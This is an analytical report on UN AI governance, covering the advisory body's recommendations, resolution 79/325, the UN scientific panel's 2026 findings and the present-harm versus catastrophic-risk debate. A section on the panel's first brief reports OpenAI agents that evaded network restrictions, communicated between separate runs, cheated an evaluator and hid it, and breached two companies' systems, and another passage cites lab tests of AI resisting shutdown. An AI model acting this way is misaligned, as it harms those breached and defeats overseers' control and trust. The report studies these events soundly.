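Guterres had allowed the advisory body to recommend the functions, form and timetable of a new international agency for AI. It decided against proposing one, because it found little appetite among member states for an expensive organisation and thought the case for enforcement powers was still unproven. But it described three developments that might change this:

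- the prospect that someone will develop AI systems that people cannot control or contain
- the use of systems that nobody can trace back to a person, company or state
- signs of "superintelligence", which the advisory body did not see in the systems of 2024

An agency could then set safety standards, investigate incidents, check that states met their obligations and coordinate emergency responses. It could also monitor systems that might threaten international peace or cause grave breaches of human rights, so its work might cover some present harms. But two of the three triggers are about extreme risks, and widespread discrimination is not a trigger.

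The advisory body compared such an agency with the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites and helps countries use nuclear power peacefully. It thought the comparison had limits. Nuclear weapons require particular materials and are expensive to build and hard to hide, but it expected AI weapons to be neither expensive nor hard to hide.

None of the triggers has a measurable threshold, and the advisory body did not say who would decide whether one had occurred. It also admitted that if governments waited for a threat to emerge, any response might come too late. It proposed a "watching brief", in which experts would monitor developments and the scientific panel could commission research on possible thresholds. That would help only if governments could agree on an agency quickly once the experts warned of a threat.

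### What member states adopted

Heads of state adopted the Global Digital Compact, a set of commitments on digital technology, by consensus on 22 September 2024, according to a timeline from the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI. The body's final report had come out only three days earlier, so it can have had little effect on the text. The interim report and months of meetings with diplomats had more time to influence the compact.

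In the Compact, states agreed to create a scientific panel and start a global dialogue on AI governance. Settling the details took several more months of negotiation in New York, according to *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*, an article from the CADE Project, a civil society project on digital policy. The UN General Assembly then adopted resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning*, on 26 August 2025.

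| Recommendation | What states did by August 2025 |
|---|---|
| Scientific panel | Created it, with 40 members |
| Policy dialogue | Created it, but with one meeting a year instead of two |
| Standards exchange | Asked existing standards organisations to work together |
| Capacity development network | Promised support through existing UN channels |
| Global fund | Asked Guterres for options for voluntary financing |
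| Global data framework | Asked for a working group on data governance |
| AI office | Relied on a general office for digital technology and a group of UN agencies |

Two of the recommendations led to new bodies, a panel and a dialogue. Both are relatively cheap, and neither can give orders to a state or a company. The panel's members serve for three years and assess existing research on AI's opportunities, risks and impacts, according to Arab News' *UN creates artificial intelligence advisory panel*. The dialogue lets governments and others compare policies and discuss cooperation. It formally launched on 25 September 2025, according to IISD's *UN Drives Global Cooperation on AI Governance*.

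Both bodies can deal with present harms and catastrophic risks. Three of the seven recommendations were about access, but none of those three led to a new body or guaranteed any money. Poorer countries gained a place in the discussion, but not the computing power, training and data that the advisory body thought they needed.

### How states' positions shaped the result

The General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote. *The UN approves the creation of a Scientific Panel* (2025), from Spain's Foreign Ministry, took this as a sign of broad support. Tony Oweke, who had represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, explained it less favorably in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance*. He wrote that governments settled for a vague text out of "political expediency" because they could not agree on detailed principles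 for the panel.

Oweke described three arguments about who might influence the panel:

- **Governments:** developing countries wanted governments to have some say in how the panel ran and more say in choosing its experts. Richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence.
- **Technology companies:** countries widely agreed that the panel needed protection from large firms, which pay for much of the world's AI research.
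- **The UN itself:** UN agencies compete for shrinking donations and for control of AI policy. States therefore limited the UN's role to administrative support, and refused to let its digital technology office run the panel's secretariat.

The last of these helps explain what happened to the proposed AI office. The advisory body had wanted one small team to coordinate the work, but states did not trust a single UN office with that role. The fate of the global fund probably has a simpler explanation, which is that rich countries would have had to pay for most of it.

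By Oweke's account, the main division was over who would control the panel, not over whether it should study present harms or catastrophic risks. He had taken one side in these negotiations, and others may remember them differently.

#### Military AI

Autonomous weapons were among the advisory body's most urgent concerns. It wrote that nobody should automate decisions to kill, and noted that 120 states supported a new treaty. Yet diplomats moved to exclude military AI from the panel and the dialogue, and the exclusion grew stronger from draft to draft:

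1. In the second UN General Assembly draft, from June 2025, they mentioned the "non-military domain" only when describing the Compact.
2. In the third UN General Assembly draft, they added that the resolution did not touch military uses of AI.
3. In the fourth UN General Assembly draft, from July, they extended the limit to everything the panel and the dialogue would do.

Under that wording, the panel could study bias in welfare software or a chatbot's ability to help a terrorist, but not an army's targeting system. States' use of AI in armed conflict had been the second most common concern in the advisory body's survey. A scientific panel could have supplied evidence to the separate UN talks on autonomous weapons, though states could cite those existing talks as a reason for the exclusion.

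### Did the report underplay extreme risk?

People who fear an AI catastrophe have good grounds to complain about the final report. The advisory body chose to focus on "near-term opportunities and risks" and mentioned extinction only as a fear that some people raised in its consultations. It left loss of control out of its classification of risks and asked experts only about the next 18 months.

The advisory body did name uncontrollable AI as a reason to create an agency, and it suggested that governments could debate a ban on developing such systems. States accepted little of its modest plan, so they would probably also have rejected a proposal for a powerful agency.

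The disagreement is largely about when to build institutions. The advisory body wanted stronger evidence before giving an agency enforcement powers, but treaties usually take years to negotiate. If AI systems could become uncontrollable sooner than that, the body's own warning about a late response supports starting earlier.

### Did it underplay corporate power?

The advisory body wrote that leaving AI governance to a few developers, or to the countries that host them, would be "deeply unfair", and complained that compliance with existing norms "rests on voluntarism". But none of its seven recommendations would impose a binding duty on a company. The proposed fund would accept donations from companies and give the private sector seats on its board.

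Some critics had already said the interim report did too little to explain how companies' secretive use of training data threatens people's rights and concentrates economic power. The advisory body responded with the data framework, which would rely on model contracts and would not create new rights over data. The body left competition law to national and regional authorities, apart from suggesting it as a possible workshop topic.

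One reason for this caution is that the UN has no competition regulator and can't break up a company in California. The advisory body also hoped that shared computing power and data would help smaller developers compete, which could weaken the largest firms without any new law.

That defence is less convincing for sexual deepfakes and AI disinformation. The advisory body wrote that companies' voluntary promises to label or remove deepfakes were not enough, and called for "binding commitments" and international cooperation. It could have recommended that states negotiate such commitments, as it did for autonomous weapons, but it left them out of the seven recommendations.

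## The UN scientific panel's first findings

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), which UN member states created in 2025, published its first findings on 1 July 2026. It has 40 members from 37 countries, who serve in a personal capacity. The UN General Assembly appointed them in February, and they first met on 3 March, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. A co-chair said they wrote the Preliminary Report in about a month and a half.

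Like the International AI Safety Report, the UN panel reviews evidence and makes no policy recommendations. Two of its members are American, whereas the 2026 Safety Report's advisory panel had no US nominee. The two Americans serve as individuals, so their membership does not mean the US government supports the UN panel.

### The co-chairs

On paper, the panel's co-chairs cover both present harms and catastrophic risks. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner who also chairs the International AI Safety Report, often warns about catastrophic risks. Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the 2021 Nobel Peace Prize, has spent much of her career exposing disinformation.

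At the launch, Ressa and Bengio each spoke about both present harms and catastrophic risks, according to a United Nations transcript. Ressa's three main points were that AI's progress is not slowing, that power over it is concentrating, and that control "is not guaranteed". She was most worried that generative AI spreads lies faster and more cheaply until people no longer share the same facts. Bengio mentioned deceptive AI systems and biological risks, but also disinformation, individual rights and the concentration of power.

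These statements fit the "address both" reply, though they don't show that anyone paired the co-chairs for this reason. Two speakers can also easily mention every risk, so the report's text, where space is limited, is a better test of how the panel weighs them.

Ressa also said that the members needed the most evidence and negotiation to agree on the most contested findings, so the result was "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling". Experts disagree more about loss of control than about sexual deepfakes, so this process may have toned down the passages on catastrophic risks more than those on present harms.

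### How much of the report each agenda gets

The panel began the summary's passage on risks with harms that have already happened: child sexual abuse material, sexual deepfakes, deaths linked to "sycophantic" chatbots (which tell users what they want to hear), misleading content and AI-assisted cyberattacks. The next paragraph begins "Looking ahead" and covers the possibility of "catastrophic outcomes". The two paragraphs are almost equal in length, at about 130 and 145 words. They overlap, because the second includes fraud and disinformation among its examples of misuse.

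The main findings have a different balance:

| Headline finding | Main subject |
|---|---|
| 1. AI is advancing faster than anyone can measure or govern it | Both kinds of risk |
| 2. Only a handful of actors have trained frontier models | Access and power |
| 3. AI's inputs and outcomes are uneven across countries and languages | Access and power, with some present harms |
| 4. The AI divide includes the capacity to influence how AI develops | Access and power |
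| 5. AI is useful only with the right skills, data and institutions | Benefits |
| 6. AI agents require a step change in governance | Mainly catastrophic risks |
| 7. AI can erode people's shared reality | Present harms |
| 8. AI is transforming human rights, including children's rights | Present harms |

Of the panel's eight findings, two are mainly about present harms, one is mainly about catastrophic risks, and one applies to both. The other four are about access, power and benefits, which also took up much of the UN advisory body's earlier report.

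The panel then covers seven domains. The page counts below are approximate because each runs from the start of one domain to the start of the next.

| Domain | Pages | Share | Main subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI science and future trends | 4 | 22% | The technology |
| Science, health, education and agriculture | 2 | 11% | Benefits |
| The economy | 1 | 6% | Jobs and inequality |
| Security, systems and the environment | 3 | 17% | Both kinds of risk |
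| Human rights, information and democracy | 3 | 17% | Present harms |
| Culture, autonomy and child safety | 2 | 11% | Present harms |
| Management and governance | 3 | 17% | Both kinds of risk |

Two domains, which make up 28% of the pages, are mainly about present harms. No domain is mainly about catastrophic risks, though the closest is security, which also covers fake media and the environment.

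Of the four boxes in the report that are mainly about a danger, three describe present harms: deaths linked to chatbots, deepfakes in elections, and medical mistranslations. The fourth is about frontier models' ability to find and exploit software flaws. The word "catastrophic" appears only twice in the main text, and "extinction" does not appear.

### Topics that the Safety Report had dropped

The 2026 International AI Safety Report narrowed its scope partly because the UN panel would provide a broader assessment. The panel covered most of the topics the Safety Report had dropped, but very unevenly. AI market concentration and the divide between countries each received at least one headline finding. Privacy and the environment received a few short passages, and copyright little more than a mention.

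The panel also gave little space to bias. It wrote that biased AI can lead to discrimination, which often affects women, children and racial minorities, but it gave no example of a person who had been denied a job, loan or benefit because of a biased system.

One reason is that the panel, like the Safety Report, chose general-purpose AI as its main topic. It discussed narrow AI mostly as a source of benefits, such as software that has helped screen more than 600,000 people in India for an eye disease. Both reports therefore give little attention to narrow systems like the one behind the Dutch fraud accusations, and neither closely examines the kind of discrimination that Executive Order 14110 and M-24-10 tried to prevent.

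### How firm the evidence is

The panel gave figures for several present harms. By one estimate, people have used the images of 1.2 million children in 11 developing countries to make sexual deepfakes. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that fights child abuse material online, assessed more than 8,000 AI-generated images and videos of abuse in 2025.

The panel described a 14-year-old boy who killed himself after becoming absorbed in conversations with a chatbot. His mother told Congress about it, and other families have brought lawsuits. The summary refers to "documented deaths", but the deaths are better established than the chatbots' part in causing them, which in several cases is still an allegation.

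Among the catastrophic risks, the evidence was strongest for cyberattacks. One frontier model had found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026 after it started using advanced models, compared with 20 to 30 a month in 2025. Both examples show that the models can find security flaws, an ability that helps defenders as well as attackers.

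The panel wrote that AI is lowering the expertise needed to make biological weapons, but that the extent of the risk remains "poorly understood". On loss of control, it cited laboratory tests in which AI systems broke safety instructions to avoid being shut down.

### What the mandate excludes

In section 4.2, the panel said it had not assessed military AI or lethal autonomous weapons, which resolution 79/325 puts outside its mandate. It also excluded the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies in the military domain.

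The exclusion of military uses leaves out both present harms, such as a faulty targeting system killing civilians, and catastrophic risks, such as a state's biological weapons. Member states chose this exclusion, so the lack of military examples doesn't show how dangerous the panel's members think these uses are.

### What the press and the UN emphasised

Coverage of the launch often put catastrophe or loss of control first:

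- Allwork.Space's *UN panel warns unchecked AI progress could pose catastrophic risks* (2026) put the most extreme outcomes in the headline.
- The Jerusalem Post's *UN panel warns AI could cause catastrophic harm to science* misread a statement by Bengio. He had said that science cannot guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm, which is not a claim about harm to science.
- Rudaw, a Kurdish news network, stressed the lack of reliable ways to control highly autonomous systems.

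Other outlets chose different themes. *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up with pace* (Moon, 2026) led with governments falling behind, and Xinhua led with the report's value as shared evidence. This sample is too small to show what most readers saw.

The UN's own news service, UN News, also changed the panel's emphasis. Its article *‘The science is here’* listed six of the panel's warnings, starting with the warning that there is no guarantee AI agents will follow instructions. It put deaths linked to chatbots third and left out sexual deepfakes and child abuse material, the first examples in the panel's summary.

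The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI contributed to this emphasis. Its press release included Bengio's statement about catastrophic harm, which several outlets used. On the web page for its *Preliminary Report*, the panel said its central warning was that safeguards are failing to keep pace with AI's capabilities. Someone who read only the coverage could easily think the report was mostly about catastrophic risks, when they are the main subject of one finding in eight.

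### The Geneva Dialogue

The report's first official use was at the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. The panel intended it as a common scientific starting point for the governments there. But the governments had only five days to read it, probably too little time to change positions they had already prepared.

At the launch, a journalist asked why the panel had not called for an international body to examine new models before release. According to the United Nations transcript, Bengio answered that recommendations would politicise the panel's work, and Ressa said that policy was a matter for the states meeting in Geneva. But the Dialogue cannot bind anyone either, so the findings have no force unless governments act on them elsewhere.

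States can also use the Dialogue to influence what the panel studies next. The panel promised to take the meeting's outcomes into account and said it was ready to accept new tasks from member states. Its next annual report is due to inform the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

### The first brief and the OpenAI incident

The panel can also publish short thematic briefs between its annual reports. It released the first on 21 September 2026, as world leaders gathered in New York for the General Assembly. The brief was about an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

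*AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, by the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, describes in its summary how AI agents behaved while OpenAI was training and testing them on cybersecurity tasks between May and July 2026. Without a human directing the individual steps, the agents got around restrictions on their network access, communicated between runs that were supposed to be separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it, and compromised parts of two companies' systems.

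The panel relied on both companies' disclosures, wider research and an independent investigation by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. OpenAI wrote in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it had first seen the breach mainly as a security issue. It later concluded that the models had resorted to "misaligned strategies to solve hard tasks", meaning ones that conflicted with what people wanted.

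#### Was it loss of control?

In the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's press release *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), Bengio named three conditions for loss of control that closely match those in the International AI Safety Report: capability, propensity and opportunity. He said all three had now come together "in a real system, not a laboratory".

People arguably lost control of the agents for a time under the panel's definition, which requires only that people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop a system. The restrictions on the agents had failed. The Safety Report's definition is stricter, requiring that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. The incident does not meet that definition, because people stopped the activity.

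The panel did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when it might happen. It warned that stopping these agents does not guarantee that people could stop more capable ones. The warning is reasonable, but one incident can't show how much harder the next would be to contain.

#### Present harm or catastrophic risk?

The incident fits both categories. It is a present harm by the scale of its damage, which was limited and has already happened, and there was an identifiable victim. *Don’t Let ‘Misaligned’ and ‘Rogue’ Agents Obscure Corporate Accountability* (Nguyen, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) lists official investigations by a US Senate subcommittee, the Federal Trade Commission and several state attorneys general.

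But people worried about loss of control had predicted that agents would evade restrictions and hide what they were doing. The case for concern no longer rests only on forecasts and staged tests, though critics can still say that the step from a breach at two companies to a catastrophe is a forecast.

#### Why did this subject come first?

In July the panel listed several possible subjects for briefs, starting with the environment and child safety, but the list did not include loss of control. Ressa also said at the launch that members had discussed a brief on children. That the panel chose loss of control for its first brief could suggest that catastrophic risks had moved ahead of present harms.

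A simpler explanation is that the panel had said it would publish briefs on pressing issues "as they arise", and a major incident had just occurred. This way of choosing subjects is still biased toward sudden events such as breaches, because discrimination or the abuse of children's images can continue for years without creating a clear occasion for a brief.

### Who is responsible?

Several critics accused the panel of drawing attention away from the people who build AI. In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) blamed the Preliminary Report's definition of AI, which he compared with earlier definitions from the European Union and the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries.

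| Definition | Who sets the system's objectives | Whether the system is "designed" |
|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | Humans | Yes |
| OECD, 2023 | Not stated | Not mentioned |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Not stated | Yes |
| UN panel, 2026 | Objectives not mentioned | Not mentioned |

The panel defined AI systems as machine systems that "perceive, learn and act". Salvaggio argued that governments adopting this language may overlook the developers who decide what a system does. He linked the wording to Bengio's concern with existential risk and argued that warnings about AI's terrifying power work as free advertising for the companies that sell it.

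Salvaggio is right about the definition, but other passages in the report name human choices. He approved of one, in which the panel wrote that decisions about design and deployment are the main drivers of harm. The panel also complained that assurance about safety depends largely on "developer goodwill". At the launch, two weeks before Salvaggio's essay, Bengio said that humans develop AI under rules and incentives that society can change.

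The dispute grew after the September brief. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argued that the agents did what OpenAI had built them to do. They reasoned that agents will logically take harmful shortcuts if a company gives them a fixed goal, removes the legitimate ways to reach it and enforces its rules weakly. They wanted the panel to focus on the company's legal liability, which would not depend on contested claims about catastrophe.

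In the brief, the panel gave a partial answer by explaining that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for behaviour that follows from "deliberate corporate choices". Tucker and colleagues acknowledge this explanation but found it unconvincing because the panel wrote elsewhere that agents "willingly" made a sacrifice for the group. The panel also accepted in its press release that the immediate lesson concerned a failure to follow basic cybersecurity practices.

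The two sides disagree most about whether better security would be enough. If careless network design was the main cause, ordinary engineering and the threat of lawsuits could prevent a repeat. If current training methods teach agents to hide what they do, more capable agents might get past even good security. OpenAI could be responsible in either case, because it chose both the training and the network.

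The panel noted that some losses could be too large for a single firm to cover. A company can compensate Hugging Face for a breach, but no company could pay for a pandemic or the collapse of a power grid, so the threat of liability might not make companies careful enough about catastrophic risks.

Nguyen and colleagues warned that investigators who focus on "rogue" agents rather than managers' decisions could end up helping OpenAI defend itself. This is a form of the distraction argument in which corporate accountability is at risk of neglect. Investigators can avoid the problem by examining both the agents' behaviour and the decisions that allowed it.

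### Questions about independence

Four days after the first brief, Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, alleged that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed AI companies it assessed. Such ties are a reason to look for influence, as in the dispute over RAND and Executive Order 14110, but they do not show that anyone changed a finding or gave one kind of risk more space.

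The panel's secretariat is another possible channel for influence. The UN's digital technology office coordinates the secretariat, although Tony Oweke, the former negotiator, had written that states refused to let that office run it. According to the panel, the secretariat does not direct the scientific work, and the UN does not review or approve the findings.

### The second brief

The panel published its second brief on 22 November, the day before a special summit on AI safety in Barbados, but the brief was mainly about access to AI. According to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026), the panel found that countries can benefit from AI without building frontier models. They can use existing systems, adapt models that anyone can download, or develop narrower ones for particular tasks.

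The *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, a summary from the UN Innovation Network, notes that people can bypass models' safety protections more easily in some languages with little training data. A country that depends on a foreign model may therefore get weaker protection as well as worse answers.

Downloadable models intensify the conflict between access and safety. They let a country keep sensitive data at home and adapt a system to its own languages, but in the Preliminary Report the panel rated their developers' ability to prevent misuse as "almost none". In its second brief, the panel called for effective guardrails on frontier models, but these would not prevent misuse by someone who had downloaded a model and removed its safeguards.

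Neither of the first two briefs was about child safety or the environment, the subjects at the top of the panel's July list.

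## Did joint documents serve both agendas? The competing claims tested

Supporters and critics make four main claims about joint documents. Some say the documents proved that governments can work on present harms and catastrophic risks together. Others say only the provisions on catastrophic risks received legal force and money. A third group says catastrophic risks got lost in a long list of other concerns. A fourth thinks the division into two agendas was a mistake, because the same tools reduce both kinds of risk.

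### Did both agendas gain?

Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist, used to accept the distraction argument but has since said he was wrong. Zvi Mowshowitz, a blogger who worries mainly about AI catastrophe, quotes him in *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*. Narayanan thinks that neither individuals nor the advocacy groups that influence policy have been distracted. He argues that since Biden's order in 2023, people working on AI ethics and people working on AI safety have often benefited from each other, "despite their general unwillingness to work together".

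If a president wants one order that satisfies everyone, each camp can gain measures it might not have won alone, even if the two camps don't cooperate. To confirm this argument, someone would have to find one camp's measure that succeeded because the other camp supported it.

Executive Order 14110 establishes only the weaker claim that a single document can serve both agendas, since it led to one binding instrument for each. There is no evidence that either instrument was stronger because the other came from the same order. Sharing a document also has a drawback, since Trump could withdraw the order's support for both agendas with one signature.

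Joint coverage has also been easy to reverse. Britain's institute dropped bias as a topic within sixteen months of its launch, and the International AI Safety Report dropped its sections on bias and privacy in its second full edition.

### Did force and money go to catastrophic risks?

Veena Dubal, a law professor at the University of California, Irvine, argued that Biden's executive order on AI set rules for national security but not for workers. She was writing in *Seven Reactions to Biden's Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence*, by Newman, Dubal and colleagues. She wrote that about 30% of large American companies tracked their staff digitally before the pandemic, and about 60% did two years later. The order told agencies to develop guidelines on such problems, but it "neither proposes nor calls for specific workplace regulations". Dubal thought much of this surveillance was so harmful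 that only a ban would be enough.

Müller and Spielkamp make the complaint about money in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from AlgorithmWatch, a group that investigates the social effects of algorithms. They argue that people who prioritize the far future receive "outsized resources", and cite the $336 million that Open Philanthropy has given to AI safety research. Open Philanthropy is a private foundation, so its spending can't show how a government document divides public funds.

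A fair test compares the duties and budgets that come from the same document. Dubal is largely right about power over private companies. Biden's order required AI developers to report to the government but imposed no new duty on private employers. Yet M-24-10, which covered the government's own AI, was the only one of the order's two binding instruments that could make anyone stop using a system. Mowshowitz, who read the order with catastrophic risk in mind, concluded in *On the Executive Order* that it "mostly demands a lot of reports".

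The order set aside no money for either agenda. Britain is better evidence for the claim about money, since its institute started with far more funding than the country's competition on discrimination. The claim fits the UN scientific panel badly, because only one of the panel's eight main findings is mainly about catastrophic risks and neither agenda has any legal force there.

### Did a long list bury catastrophic risks?

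Fair Observer's *The UN's New AI Panel* (2026), an opinion essay from April, objects that the UN scientific panel's broad mandate misses the most urgent subject, artificial general intelligence (AGI). It describes AGI as AI that could solve new problems, rewrite its own code and pursue goals beyond human control. It calls on Secretary-General Guterres to make AGI the panel's main focus.

Jerome Glenn, a futurist who chairs an expert panel on AGI, also wanted a separate track. In *Work Must Begin Today on Forging International Agreements on Global Governance* (2026), he proposed a UN General Assembly session on AGI alone. It would consider an observatory, a certification system, a UN convention and a study of whether to create an agency. He argues that the work is urgent because agreeing on global rules will be slow, and if people lose reliable control of an AGI, they may have no way to regain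 it.

Mowshowitz makes the more political complaint that AI ethics has been "poisoning the well" for work on existential risk, so that the word "safety" itself has become unacceptable to the Trump administration. If he is right, joint documents created political opposition to the catastrophic-risk agenda as well as diluting it.

If long lists of risks draw attention away from catastrophic ones, narrow documents should treat catastrophic risks better. Some broad documents support the complaint. The UN advisory body left loss of control out of its classification of risks, and Biden's order mentioned it only in a definition and a list of tests. But Trump's June 2026 order, which is short and almost entirely about cybersecurity, doesn't mention loss of control. The UN panel has a broad mandate, yet it chose loss of control for its first brief, five months after the Fair Observer essay. The length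 of the list therefore matters less than what the drafters consider urgent.

### Is the division itself a mistake?

In 2023 Brauner and Chan argued that both kinds of risk have the same causes and need some of the same remedies, such as independent audits. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) goes further and argues that present harms could make a catastrophe more likely. A risk factor in this sense can make another danger worse or harder to handle, even if it doesn't cause the catastrophe itself. Müller and Spielkamp describe one possible chain, in which violations of human rights weaken democracy, weaker democracies fail to coordinate, and countries then can't deal with threats to their existence.

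Some people who doubt the danger of extinction also favor tools that serve both agendas. In Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Blake Richards and three co-authors call extinction by a rogue AI extremely unlikely, but think researchers can reduce the risk by working on "tangible and pressing challenges", without making extinction a global priority.

The best evidence for this claim would be a single tool that had reduced both kinds of risk. The documents offer three candidates:

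- **Testing:** Biden's reporting rule covered tests for dangerous abilities but not for bias, while M-24-10 made agencies check some of their own systems for discrimination. The tests were different, and different people had to run them.
- **Incident reporting:** Biden's order included a system for tracking clinical errors, which covered only healthcare. The UN advisory body proposed that states share serious AI incidents of any kind, but only voluntarily.
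- **Liability:** None of the joint documents made developers legally liable for harm.

The claim about shared tools is therefore plausible but largely untested. It also faces three objections.

Nikolas Guggenberger, a contributor to the collection by Newman and colleagues, points out that the two kinds of risk can call for opposite policies. If AI could cause a catastrophe, a government should limit access to powerful models and keep dangerous knowledge secret. But if the main danger is that a few firms will abuse their power, the government should widen access as much as possible. The UN panel faced the same conflict over models that anyone can download.

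Müller and Spielkamp accept that work on near risks and work on distant risks could in theory help each other, but they think this fails when people multiply a small probability by an enormous number of future lives. For example, a 1% chance of losing ten trillion future lives would count as 100 billion deaths, more than twelve times the number of people alive today. The harm from biased software would always look small by comparison. But the International AI Safety Report and the UN panel avoided this calculation, since neither gave a probability for loss of control. The objection therefore applies to some advocates and donors more than to the documents.

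In *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"* (2023), Brian Chen, policy director of the research institute Data & Society, doubted that shared tools were enough. He called it "smart politics" to put both agendas under the name of safety, but feared that this would limit critics to audits, standards and reports, leaving no room to challenge mass data collection or the declining power of workers. He compared the approach to President Truman's promise of a "right to safety" for Black Americans threatened by white mobs. Drawing on the political scientist Naomi Murakawa, he argued that Truman's promise led to better-run police departments rather than less state violence. Dubal's proposed ban on workplace surveillance is the kind of remedy Chen had in mind, and Biden's order contained nothing like it.

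The division between present harms and catastrophic risks also leaves out some concerns of poorer countries. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that neither fears of extinction nor the usual list of immediate harms describes what AI may do to the global South. The United Nations introduced its panel and dialogue as ways to promote sustainable development and "bridge digital divides", goals that belong to neither agenda.

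### Three explanations for neglect

When a document treats one agenda weakly, critics often assume that the other displaced it. At least two other explanations are possible, and each predicts something different.

| Explanation | What we would expect to see | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Crowding out | One agenda gains the staff, money or space that the other loses | Both shrink, or the neglected one also shrinks where the other is absent |
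| Political rejection | Officials object to the agenda itself, including outside AI policy | Officials support it whenever it costs the other agenda nothing |
| Lack of legal power | Soft wording for any risk that the author has no power to act on | The author had a suitable power and left it unused |

#### Crowding out

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the distraction argument into the supposed effects of talk about existential risk, such as more hype and investment in AI. It then examines what the argument must establish for each effect: that it occurred, that the talk caused it, and that it took something away from work on present harms. Investment rose, for example, but ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the fear of existential risk.

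Britain's institute is the most likely case of crowding out, because it kept its work on weapons and loss of control but gave up its work on bias. Records showing that staff or money moved from bias to the other two subjects would strengthen this explanation. Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) instead attributes the change to alignment with new American priorities.

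When the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report dropped bias, its sections on weapons and loss of control also shrank, so they did not take the space that bias had occupied.

#### Political rejection

The Trump administration's treatment of discrimination fits this explanation best. Trump's instruction to give disparate-impact cases low priority also covered cases unrelated to AI. Compliance Hub's *Trump's AI Executive Order* notes that federal laws on jobs and housing had long required people to avoid unjustified disparate impacts. Competition from catastrophic AI risks can't explain a change that wasn't limited to AI.

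Trump's December 2025 order on state AI laws also told the Federal Trade Commission to treat some state rules as requiring deception. Tech Policy Press' *How Trump's AI Executive Order Gets It Wrong on Civil Rights* argues that this turns a consumer protection law against the people it protects. The dispute is over whether rules against discrimination are legitimate, not whether another AI risk deserves the funding more.

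Politicians have rejected the catastrophic agenda too. After Vice President Vance's speech in Paris, the researcher Sayash Kapoor told Princeton University that Vance was partly opposing the idea that making AI safer means shutting it down. Kapoor thought the debate had moved from evidence towards speculation about existential risk. His view suggests that talk of extinction damaged the reputation of AI safety, whereas Mowshowitz blames talk of bias. Both men are guessing at politicians' motives. The administration attacked both diversity programmes and burdensome regulation, so its policies don't settle which man is right.

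#### Lack of legal power

Ifeoma Ajunwa, a law professor at Emory University, wanted Biden's order to empower the National Labor Relations Board to enforce bargaining over AI at work. But the Board is an independent agency that Biden could not command.

Governments can also choose soft wording. Just Security observes that the word "voluntary" appears in both key provisions of Trump's June 2026 order, which cover sharing software flaws and reviewing frontier models. Biden had already compelled developers to report, and Trump's own officials soon used export law to restrict Anthropic's models, so a lack of legal power can't fully explain why the review was voluntary.

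Companies and researchers have other reasons to neglect a risk. *Brainrot* (2026), a paper on AI's effects on people's skills and mental health, suggests that they put more effort into risks that the law already covers, that affect profits, or that are easy to identify. By that reasoning, existing law should help draw attention to discrimination, while slow damage to people's thinking may get little attention even if nobody is talking about catastrophe.

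### What experiments show about crowding out

The most direct test so far comes from Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The two political scientists at the University of Zurich ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in total:

1. **February 2024:** 3,000 Americans.
2. **May 2024:** 1,500 Americans and 1,500 people in Britain.
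3. **June 2024:** 4,800 Americans.

Hoes and Gilardi balanced each sample for gender and political ideology, and nobody took part twice. They assigned each participant to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines, with short introductions, about either AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits. The control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that differences in tone would not affect the answers.

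Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years, and how large their impact would be. The table shows how the existential headlines changed the ratings. An adjusted P value is roughly the chance of a result at least this strong if the headlines had no effect, corrected for testing many hypotheses. Researchers usually look for a value below 0.05.

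| Rating | Scale | Study | Change in points | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential risks | 1–5 | 1 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| | 1–5 | 3 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | 1–10 | 3 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harms | 1–5 | 1 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| | 1–5 | 3 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | 1–10 | 3 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms | 1–10 | 2 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
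| | 1–10 | 3 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harms | 1–10 | 2 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | 1–10 | 3 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Six of the last seven changes are positive, though only one of those is statistically clear. If headlines about extinction distracted people from immediate harms, all seven should be negative. Whichever headlines they had read, participants also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to cause them.

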